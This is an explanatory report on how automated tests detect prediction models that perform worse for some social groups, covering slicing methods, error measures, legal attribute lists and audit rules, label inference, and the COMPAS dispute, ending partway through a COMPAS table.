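# How automated tests find prediction models that fail some social groups more than others

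## What a group performance disparity is and why an average hides it

A prediction model is a program that uses known facts about a case, such as a patient's age and past diagnoses, to guess something not yet known, such as whether the patient will need a hospital bed within the year. Lenders, employers, universities, hospitals and courts use such models, and all of the models make mistakes. A group performance disparity is a difference between groups of people in how often, or how badly, a model is wrong. Automated testing tools look for these disparities by separating a model's results by group and comparing the errors.

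Testers divide results by group because an overall average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose someone tests a model on 10,000 people, 9,500 from a majority group and 500 from a minority group. The model errs on 4% of the majority, or 380 people, and 24% of the minority, or 120 people. Those 500 mistakes give an overall error rate of 5%, which is close to the majority's rate but far below the minority's.

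The overall error is a weighted sum, in which each group counts according to its share of the test:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 3.8% + 1.2% = 5%

A group that makes up 5% of the population can add at most five percentage points to the total error rate, even if the model is wrong about every member. The average can also hide changes over time. If the minority's error rate doubled from 24% to 48%, the total would rise only from 5% to 6.2%. If the majority's error rate fell from 4% to 2.7% over the same period, the total would return to about 5%, and anyone who watched only the average would miss both changes.

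*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a system that is right about all 90 members of one group and wrong about all 10 members of another, yet has an accuracy of 90%. The paper discusses a remedy called disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires drug companies to break down clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

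The same pattern appears in real data. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) examines a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It measures error by log loss, which is zero for a perfect model, grows as the model puts more confidence in wrong answers, and is 0.693 for a model that gives everyone a fifty-fifty chance. Across 30,000 people the loss was 0.35, but it was 0.22 for women and 0.41 for men. For the 400 or so people with doctorates it was 0.56, not very far from the fifty-fifty model, but they make up little more than 1% of the data and hardly affect the overall figure. The model did worse for men and the highly educated, so the worse-served group is not always the disadvantaged one.

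A group's error rate is also an average, so it can hide differences within the group. For this reason, auditors of facial analysis software examined darker-skinned women as an intersectional group (people who share two or more attributes).

Developers of large models seldom publish much about how performance differs between social groups. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 developers' release reports for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention and 3 a detailed account. Reports from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.82 on performance disparity. Across all the social topics in the study, outside evaluators scored 2.64 and developers 0.77. Part of this gap comes from the study's method, because the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching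 for those topics.

### Test sets, slices and the four outcomes

To count a model's errors, a tester needs cases with known outcomes. Testers usually set aside part of the data before training and run the finished model on this held-out test set. Training records are unsuitable for this because a model can score well on them by memorizing them.

A slice is a subset of test cases that meet a describable condition. Chung and colleagues build slices by joining conditions on the columns of a table, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". They prefer short descriptions, which people can understand and act on, and large slices, because a tiny one has little effect on the model's quality. The preference for large slices suits an engineer who wants to improve the average, but it is less suited to finding small groups that the model serves badly.

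Within a slice, a yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a model flags patients it predicts will need hospital care within a year, and is tested on 1,100 patients in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| True positives (flagged, needed care) | 160 | 24 | 184 |
| False negatives (not flagged, needed care) | 40 | 16 | 56 |
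| False positives (flagged, needed no care) | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| True negatives (not flagged, needed no care) | 720 | 54 | 774 |
| Base rate | 20% | 40% | 21.8% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 23.3% |
| Precision | 67% | 80% | 68% |
| Overall error | 12% | 22% | 12.9% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, which is 200 of the 1,000 patients in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, 80 of 800 in group A. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, 16 of 40 in group B. Clinicians often quote its complement, sensitivity, which is 60% for group B. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In group B, 24 of the 30 flagged patients needed care.

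Which group the model serves worse depends on the measure. The false positive rate is the same for both groups. Precision is higher for group B, where four in five flags are correct, compared with two in three for group A. But the model misses sick people in group B twice as often as in group A. A tester who had decided beforehand to measure only precision would have reported that the model works better for group B.

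Group B's base rate is also twice group A's, which makes any performance gap between them harder to interpret. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that a model that performs as well as possible for every group will not usually perform equally well for all of them, because the best attainable score depends on the data, which tend to differ between groups. So a disparity does not by itself prove that someone built the model badly.

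Differences in base rates don't explain every disparity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes patient groups that an automatic search found for models that detect enlarged hearts. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across those groups, so in the worst group the model missed nine cases in ten. Because sensitivity counts only people who have the condition, differences in how common the condition is cannot produce such a range on their own. The groups from the search also showed larger gaps than groups defined in the usual way, from recorded patient and imaging data.

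### Groups that a law lists and groups that someone judges to matter

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell's *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Act's list depends on the setting. Title VI, which binds agencies that receive federal funds, covers race, color and national origin, and Title VII, which binds employers with 15 or more workers, adds religion and sex. Age and disability come under other laws. Software engineers use the term more loosely. *Fairness Testing*, a 2022 survey of the field by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, treats "protected" and "sensitive" attributes as the same thing and includes any characteristic that calls for protection against unfairness.

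A societally important group is one whose treatment matters for social reasons, whether or not a law protects it. No statute lists these groups, so someone has to judge which they are. In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose groups for which a predictor of student failure at Britain's Open University might do badly. These included disabled students, students from poorer backgrounds, those with little earlier education, those who had attempted the course before, and those living in the North or in Wales. British law protects disability but not poverty or region of residence, though many people would think a model that failed poor or Welsh students had a serious defect. Repeat students are harder to classify, because a university may care a great deal about them without regarding them as a social group.

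### Unequal accuracy, unequal outcomes and offensive portrayal

Someone who complains that a model treats a group badly may mean that the model is wrong about the group's members more often, that it gives them less, or that its output insults them. Each complaint needs a different test.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of loan software that approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40. The approval rates are unequal, but they don't measure accuracy, which depends on which applicants would have repaid.

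Outcomes can differ between groups even when a model makes no mistakes. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (Whang, Tae and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that correctly predicts whether each of five white and five black people will reoffend. It makes the positive prediction for two of the white people (40%) and four of the black people (80%). If an engineer shifts the cutoff until both groups receive that prediction equally often, two white people wrongly receive it and accuracy falls to 80%. The error rate is now 40% for white people and zero for black people, so removing the difference in outcomes has created a performance disparity.

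Offensive portrayal concerns what a system's output expresses about people. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) cites Google's photo software, which labeled black people as gorillas. The label was both an insult and a misclassification, so a count of wrong labels by skin color might have caught it. But the count would have given it no more weight than a harmless mix-up between a chair and a stool. A text generator that produces a fluent stereotype may make no countable error at all.

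Papers use different terms for group performance disparities and related harms. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses "capability fairness" for performance that is equal, or justifiably different, across groups. It distinguishes this from allocational harm, the inequitable distribution of things like loans and jobs, and from representational harm, which is offensive portrayal. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) uses "quality-of-service harm" when a system works worse for some people, and includes the extra effort those people must make to get the same use out of it. Reuel and colleagues describe disparate performance as "unequal outcomes", so a term's definition is a safer guide than the term itself. This report is about unequal accuracy, and covers outcomes and portrayal only where a test measures them.

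### The steps of an automated test

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, psychologists studying school and hiring tests had proposed comparing groups by true positive rate and by precision as early as 1973. Software engineers began to work seriously on the problem only in the 2010s. In 2015, Tramèr and colleagues argued that programmers should look for unfair associations as they do for other bugs, and built a tool called FairTest to help them. Two years later, Galhotra and colleagues released Themis, which generates its own test inputs to measure discrimination. Chen and colleagues later collected 100 papers on fairness testing and found that 89% of the field's publications had appeared since 2019.

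A programmer can often tell from a single input and its output that a program is broken, but a tester can't tell from a single wrong prediction whether a model fails one group more than others. Tools for finding these disparities therefore compare many cases. They do this in different ways, but the work falls into six steps.

1. Choose the attributes. The tester decides which characteristics may define a group, such as sex, age, disability or region, and needs some way of knowing who belongs where.

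2. Choose the error measure. There is no shortage of candidates: Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, extracted 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers, 367 of them concerned with fairness.

3. Generate candidate slices. A program can combine column values exhaustively, or an expert or a language model can propose slices worth trying. Exhaustive lists grow fast. Four columns of the Open University data, with two sexes, three age bands, a yes-or-no entry for disability and 13 regions, already yield 503 possible slices.

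4. Rank them. Sorting by the size of the gap alone pushes tiny, erratic slices to the top. Chung and colleagues first require a minimum gap, then put slices with the fewest conditions first and larger slices ahead of smaller ones.

5. Check them against chance. A small slice can look bad through bad luck, and a long list of slices will almost certainly contain some that do. With a 5% risk of false alarm on each test, Chung and colleagues calculate, eight tests carry a 34% risk of at least one.

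6. Report. The output should give each surviving slice, its size and its gap in terms that someone responsible for the model can use.

Rauba and colleagues show what such a report looks like for a healthcare model. One hypothesis was that the model would do worse on elderly patients. The program tested this on the slice "age 72 or over" and found that accuracy there differed from the average by 19.4 percentage points, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.) Another, equally plausible hypothesis was that the model would do worse on patients with several illnesses at once. The difference for that group was 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.90, and the program marked the hypothesis as unsupported. Both differences are absolute values, and the test described in the paper checks only whether accuracy on a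 slice differs from the average. A usable report must also state the direction, because a model that was 19.4 points more accurate on elderly patients would produce the same two numbers.

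## Choosing the groups and finding out who belongs to them

A test's list of attributes limits what it can find. If a lender's records don't include disability, a test that uses those records can't detect that the lender's model fails disabled applicants. Mistakes in choosing the groups, or in working out who belongs to them, affect every later result.

Barocas and colleagues treat the choice of groups as one of eleven decisions in designing a disaggregated evaluation, and several of the others limit it. One is who runs the test. Outsiders may be more credible than developers and may think of groups the developers overlooked, but they can usually observe only a system's inputs and outputs. Another is which part of the system to test. A program that identifies faces depends on a separate program that first detects them. If testers use only photographs in which the detector found a face, they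 leave out everyone it missed, who may come mostly from one group. A third is the setting. A laboratory test of a face-recognition door may use better-lit photographs than the door's camera takes, and it leaves out the guard who can overrule the machine.

### Exploring and confirming

The goal of a test determines how many groups it can cover. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis chosen in advance and aim for conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which look for possible disparities without trying to settle whether they are real. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. A program that searches hundreds of slices of the data for bad results is also exploratory, so its findings are hypotheses for a later confirmatory test.

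It is hard to confirm that a model fails people because of their group, since groups also differ in other ways that affect its performance. When the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition, the systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for black or white people. NIST noted that the cause might be a difference between the groups in how much time had passed between the two photographs.

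Testers can deal with such factors in three ways. They can use data that resemble the people and conditions the system will be used with, which is easy but leaves any accidental correlations in place. They can hold a factor constant, for instance by testing only people without glasses, but they will miss a fault that affects women with glasses more than men with glasses. Or they can vary the factor and report results for every combination of group and condition. This gives the most conclusive answer but needs the most data, because every added group multiplies the number of combinations. A confirmatory test therefore usually covers a few groups defined by one or two attributes.

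### What discrimination law lists and leaves out

Testers can take a list of attributes from discrimination law, but the list varies from place to place. The table compares the main US federal employment laws, the UK's Equality Act 2010, and Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

| | US federal employment law | UK Equality Act | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, race, religion, disability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
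| Age | 40 and over | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | As part of sex | Yes | Yes |
| Gender reassignment | As part of sex | Yes | Not named |
| Genetic features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marriage or civil partnership | No | Yes | Not named |
| Language | No | No | Yes |
| Social origin, property, birth | No | No | Yes |
| Region of residence, income, dialect | No | No | Not named |

The Charter has the longest list, and it is open-ended because the Charter forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The American and British lists are closed, though courts have widened some entries. For example, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination.

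None of the three includes region of residence, income or dialect. Some of these overlap with a protected attribute. British law counts national origin as part of race, so it covers discrimination against someone for being Welsh but not for living in Wales. The region column in the Open University data records only where students live. Income and dialect are often correlated with race, so a tester may find a racial disparity that is really a dialect disparity, or the reverse. A speech recognizer that works poorly for a rural accent may harm a group that no discrimination law lists.

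The laws also concern how organizations treat people, and none of them directly requires equal error rates. A tester who copies a legal list gets the groups that legislators thought people might discriminate against, but a model can also fail groups that nobody set out to mistreat.

### What New York City makes auditors test

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the audit's calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its candidates who move forward, and divides it by the highest rate of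 any group to get the group's impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. They do not have to look at age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. They also do not have to count errors, so a tool that chose the best-qualified men and picked women at random could have a perfect impact ratio of 1.00 if it chose the same share of men and women.

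The department's own example, which covers 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race, shows how the rule works for small groups. White men have the highest selection rate, 215 of 412, or 52.2%. Native American women have the lowest, 7 of 17, or 41.2%, so their impact ratio is 0.789. Theirs is the only ratio below 0.8, and under US federal guidelines a ratio that low is generally evidence of adverse impact. But the rule lets an auditor exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means 51 or fewer people. That would remove Native American women, Native American men and Pacific Islander women, leaving 0.806, for black men, as the lowest ratio. There is a statistical case for the exemption, since one more selected woman would have raised the ratio for Native American women from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor must also justify the exclusion and publish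 the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could still calculate the missing ratio.

One audit can combine data from several employers. An employer may rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Combining data helps when samples are small, but a tool that selects few women at one firm can still pass because of its results at the others.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

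### The EU's rule on using sensitive data

In Europe, testers may have trouble getting permission to use the attributes. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data. Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a* lists these as including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade-union membership, genetic and health data, and sexual orientation. Age, sex and region are not on the list, so testers can use them under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Disability would normally count as health data.

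The restriction protects people from misuse of their data, but it can also hide a model's failures. As van Bekkum (2025) argued in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, providers can't remove bias without sensitive data. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore made an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In July 2026 the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a wider exception in a new Article 4a. The new exception also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permit applications, where bias could cut some groups off from public services.

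The exception applies only where the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it comes with these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonyms.
- It restricts and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
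- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could prevent an outside auditor from seeing the data. The deletion rule may also force a company to collect the data again if it wants to repeat its test a year later.

Article 4a states that it does not oblige the newly included organizations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. So in late 2026, the law already permits testing with sensitive data but does not yet require testing.

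### Four attributes and their difficulties

Many datasets code gender only as male or female, so non-binary people either have no entry or appear under a label they would reject. This can hide a large disparity. Barocas and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system with a false negative rate of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people. If a dataset records 990 women and 10 non-binary people as "female", and all of them have the outcome the system should detect, the false negative rate for the combined group is 1.09%. A tester would see almost no sign that the system misses non-binary people ten times as often. A transgender person's official document may also list the sex assigned at birth, so two records of the same person can disagree.

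Age is continuous, so a tester must decide where one group ends and the next begins. Suppose a model is tested on 100 people from each decade of life from their 20s to their 70s, and its error rate is 30% for people in their 70s and 10% for every other decade. With a cutoff at 70, the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points. With a cutoff at 40, the age at which US employment law starts to protect workers from age discrimination, the error rate is 10% for the younger group and 15% for the older. If the error rate were also 30% for people in their 20s, the cutoff at 40 would make the younger group look worse off, at 20% against 15%.

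Software can choose the cut-points based on where the model's errors fall. *FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) describes an IBM tool of the same name that does this in two ways. One method finds the shortest range of ages that contains a given share of the records, such as 90%, and narrows it in steps of about 5%. If accuracy falls after a step, the narrower range is a candidate slice. If accuracy rises, the model must be less accurate on at least one of the two strips just removed, so the tool checks both. It then discards the densest range and repeats the process on the remaining records until too few are left. The other method fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as "is this person under 30?", to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The tool keeps the branches where wrong answers are concentrated.

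Ackerman and colleagues tried FreaAI on census records like those described earlier, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model was right for 85.2% of all 14,653 people, but for only 79.7% of the 8,538 aged 33 to 64. Its accuracy for everyone else was therefore about 93%, roughly 13 points higher. A tester who had divided people into young and old would have split the 33-to-64 group and seen a smaller gap, or perhaps none. Part of the 13-point gap probably arises because relatively few people under 33 in these records have high incomes, so a model can be right about most of them by always predicting that they earn $50,000 or less.

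The two methods don't always find the same groups. In a test on 300 German credit records, the narrowing method flagged borrowers aged 21 and those aged 22 as separate slices. The model was right about one of the four 21-year-olds and three of the seven 22-year-olds, compared with 76.3% of borrowers overall. The decision tree instead flagged a single band from 19 to 29. Neither method stopped at 25, although borrowers under 25 were already known to be a source of bias in these data. Because FreaAI picks ranges for their bad results, a range will tend to look worse in the data used to find it than in new data. This matters a great deal for a group as small as the four 21-year-olds, but hardly at all for a band of 8,538 people.

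Disability often appears as a single yes-or-no column, as in the Open University data, which puts a blind student and a student with chronic pain in the same group. Suppose a speech recognizer fails on 50% of requests from people with a speech impairment and 5% of requests from everyone else. If 20 of 100 disabled users have a speech impairment and all users make equally many requests, the failure rate for disabled people is 14%. That is well below the rate for the 20 and well above the rate for the other 80, which is the same 5% as for non-disabled users. The column also depends on who chose to disclose a condition and how the form defined disability. Some people never get into the data. Barocas and colleagues cite research in which many disabled people were unable to record and upload the speech or video samples that might have improved systems for people like them.

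When people are grouped by region, the measured error rates depend on the size of the units and where their boundaries fall. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose a model errs on 10% of people everywhere except in one town of 200, where it errs on 40%. The error rate would be 13% in a county of 2,000 that includes the town, but only 10.3% in a region of 20,000, almost hiding the problem. If the border between two counties of 2,000 ran through the middle of the town, each county would have an error rate of 11.5%. Smaller units would reveal the town's high error rate, but because they contain fewer people, their error rates vary more by chance.

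### When nobody recorded the attribute

Test data often omit people's group membership. In the New York example, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of every ratio and reports only their number. If people who decline to answer differ from those who answer, the ratios don't represent the whole applicant pool.

Asking people which groups they belong to is usually the best remedy, and Barocas and colleagues consider it especially important when official documents may conflict with how people describe themselves. Facebook, for example, released videos of paid actors who had stated their own age and gender. But recruiting people is slow and expensive, and the owners of an existing dataset often have no way to contact the people in it. Some people will not want to answer, because a list of members of a persecuted or stigmatized group could be used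 to harm them.

Testers who can't ask people which groups they belong to may have observers label photographs or recordings. An observer reports how a person appears, which may differ from how that person identifies. Barocas and colleagues distinguish social constructs, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Labeling observable properties avoids some of the difficulty, though someone still has to decide what counts as "short hair." But a disparity by skin tone doesn't establish a disparity by race, since every racial group includes a wide range of skin tones.

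To label skin tone, observers compare a photograph with a standard scale. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and was developed by a dermatologist in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. It was first designed for white skin, so it distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and includes more dark ones. With either scale, lighting and camera settings can change the label. The labels can still show that a dataset has too few images of some groups. Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software, found that women with darker skin made up 7.4% of the images in one standard dataset and 4.4% in another, and it introduced a new dataset as a result.

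Where there is no photograph, testers can estimate race from a name and address. US regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding to check for discrimination in lending, because American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race outside mortgage lending. It starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

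P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are black, and an applicant with that surname lives in an area where 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 100,000 of its black people live. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for black, so the estimated probability that the applicant is black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 73%. A tester who labels every such applicant black will mislabel 27% of them. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

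Inferring people's groups also raises ethical problems. Barocas and colleagues warn that it imposes labels on people, and that treating a visible trait as the mark of a group can be stigmatizing.

### How wrong labels change a measured gap

For example, a model might be tested on 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. It is wrong about 10% of group A (80 people) and 20% of group B (40 people), so the true gap in error rates is 10 percentage points. The tester doesn't know each person's group and relies on observers to identify it. They mistake 80 members of A for members of B, and 50 members of B for members of A.

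If the observers' mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, the group labeled B contains 150 real members, with 30 errors, and 80 members of A, with 8 errors. Its error rate is 38 out of 230, or 16.5%. The group labeled A has 82 errors among 770 people, or 10.6%. The measured gap is 5.9 points, little more than half the true one. In general, when the two kinds of mistake are unrelated within each group,

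measured gap = true gap × (share of labeled B who are really B − share of labeled A who are really B)

Here the result is 10 × (0.652 − 0.065) = 5.9. Labels of this kind shrink the measured gap, and an observer who guessed at random would reduce it to zero.

But observers and models often make mistakes on the same cases, such as dark or blurred photographs. Suppose the 80 members of A whom the observers misclassify as B are mostly people in bad photographs, and the model errs on 24 of them instead of 8. It still makes 80 errors in group A overall.

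| | Error rate, labeled A | Error rate, labeled B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| Labeling mistakes unrelated to model errors | 10.6% | 16.5% | 5.9 points |
| Labeling mistakes concentrated in bad photographs | 8.6% | 23.5% | 14.9 points |

The same number of wrong labels now exaggerates the gap by half, so testers can't assume that inferred labels understate the gap. If they can get self-reported membership for even a sample of people, they can measure how often the labels are wrong and whether the model makes more errors on the mislabeled cases.

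### Whose categories the tests use

In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that testers take their demographic categories and their ideas of fairness and harm from a few rich Western countries, then present the results as universal. Test data leave out many dialects, Indigenous languages and communities with oral traditions, so a system can pass a fairness test and still fail those people. They also object to using the majority's performance as the standard, because this treats every departure from it as a deficiency. Finally, they argue that error counts miss how people experience a failure, since a mistake that looks trivial in a test may feel to the user like one more small insult.

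Barcomb and colleagues also raise objections that go beyond test design, including the low pay of workers in the global South who label much of the data. They say the environmental harm from large models falls hardest on people vulnerable to climate change. Some communities may reject a system altogether and not want to help improve it.

The paper sets out a position and a research agenda and reports no new measurements. Its criticism about missing groups is well founded, and is also a reason for more testing. Its proposals include building test sets for particular countries, as researchers have done for South Korea with the KorNAT dataset. It also proposes recording where people within a culture disagree, and having the affected groups help define fairness as well as label data.

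The objection to measuring groups against the majority applies to some tests more than others. New York's impact ratio compares every group with the group that did best. In DCWP's second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", 16 Hispanic men and 4 Pacific Islander men have the highest rate, and white men have a ratio of 0.47. A tester could also set a minimum accuracy for every group instead of comparing groups with each other.

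The charge that these tests are culturally biased is stronger for some kinds of prediction than for others. If a speech recognizer writes down the wrong words, speakers of the dialect can say what the right ones were, so testers can count the errors without relying on a Western theory of fairness. The charge applies more to a chatbot that gives advice about family duties, because people from different cultures may disagree about which answer is correct, and a tester has to take a side before calculating an error rate.

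A correct error rate can be irrelevant if the model predicts the wrong thing. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) cite a system that predicted patients' health costs when hospitals wanted to know their medical needs. They consider group error rates important, but they also want auditors to ask who chose the system's objective and whether the people it affects can challenge its decisions.

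## Choosing the error measure and the comparison

After choosing the groups, testers must decide what counts as doing worse, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose a model flags people it predicts will have some outcome, and a tester tries it on 1,200 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 600 | 480 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 390 | 312 |
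| Not flagged, with the outcome | 210 | 168 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 260 | 208 |
| Not flagged, without the outcome | 340 | 512 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 43.3% | 28.9% |
| Accuracy | 60.8% | 68.7% |

There is no disparity in precision or false negative rates, but the model's accuracy is 7.8 percentage points lower for group A, and there is a gap of 14.4 points in false positive rates. All of these results are calculated correctly, so more data would not resolve the difference between them.

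### What each measure compares

In the definitions below, Y is the true outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), Ŷ is the model's prediction, and S is its score, a probability between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Difference between groups in P(Ŷ = Y) |
| False positive gap | Difference in P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) |
| False negative gap | Difference in P(Ŷ = 0 given Y = 1) |
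| Equalized odds | The false positive gap and the false negative gap are both zero |
| Equal opportunity | The false negative gap is zero, where Y = 1 is the desirable outcome |
| Predictive parity | Precision, P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1), is the same in every group |
| Calibration within groups | In every group, P(Y = 1 given S = s) = s, for every score s |
| Average loss gap | Difference in the mean of a penalty such as log loss |

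*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the terms "equalized odds" and "equal opportunity". Equal selection rates, which New York's audits check, are not in the table because they don't depend on Y.

Researchers define calibration in two ways. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses the definition in the table. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) requires only that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in each group. If 40% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome in both groups, the score meets the second definition but not the first. The second definition also works for scores that are not probabilities, such as a rating from 1 to 10.

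A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because precision depends on how far above the cutoff the flagged people score. Suppose the model flags everyone who scores above 50%. If the flagged people in one group all score 60% and those in the other all score 80%, precision is 60% in the first group and 80% in the second.

Average loss needs no cutoff, so it suits models whose users read the score itself. But it depends heavily on the group's base rate. A model that gives everyone their group's base rate has a log loss of 0.325 in a group with a base rate of 10%, and 0.693 in a group with a base rate of 50%, where outcomes are harder to predict.

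### The harm behind each error

How a false positive affects someone depends on the task. In this table, the positive prediction is that an applicant will repay, a patient is ill, or two photographs show the same person.

| | Loan | Diagnosis | Face match |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | A borrower takes on a debt they can't repay, and the lender loses money | A healthy person has needless tests or treatment | A stranger gets into an account, or police arrest the wrong person |
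| False negative | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | Treatment starts late or never | The system locks out the rightful user |
| Poor calibration in one group | Its members pay too much interest, or too little, for their real risk | Doctors give its members too little or too much care | The same similarity score is weaker evidence of identity for its members |

One kind of error can be much more serious than the other. A traveler whom a passport gate fails to recognize usually has to wait for an officer. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after face recognition software wrongly matched him to an assault suspect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. It reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the US by March 2026.

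Accuracy counts missed illnesses and false alarms equally, so comparing accuracy between groups can miss a serious disparity. If a model makes ten mistakes per hundred patients in each of two groups, its accuracy is the same for both, even if all the mistakes in one group are missed illnesses and all those in the other are false alarms. Accuracy is even less informative when an illness is rare, because a model that never diagnoses a disease affecting 1% of each group is still 99% accurate for both.

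Testers also need to state which prediction they call positive. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid is a false positive if the lender's model predicts default, but a false negative if it predicts repayment, so the choice determines which column of a report counts that error.

### Why the measures conflict

All measures based on yes-or-no predictions are calculated from the same four counts, so the values of some determine the values of others. For a group of N people, p denotes the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) denotes precision.

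1. The number of people with the outcome is pN. The model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them, which are the true positives.
2. Precision is the true positives' share of everyone flagged, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The number of people without the outcome is (1 − p)N. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate.

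The result is an identity that Chouldechova used to explain a dispute over criminal risk scores:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the example at the start of this section, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups. With a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43%. With a base rate of 0.4, it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 29%. Retraining the model cannot close this gap unless PPV or FNR is allowed to differ between the groups. The main exception is a model with no false positives, since a PPV of 1 makes the false positive rate zero whatever the base rate.

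### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of everyone rated in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the defendants scored before trial and matched them to later arrest records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They calculated the error rates from 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

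| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
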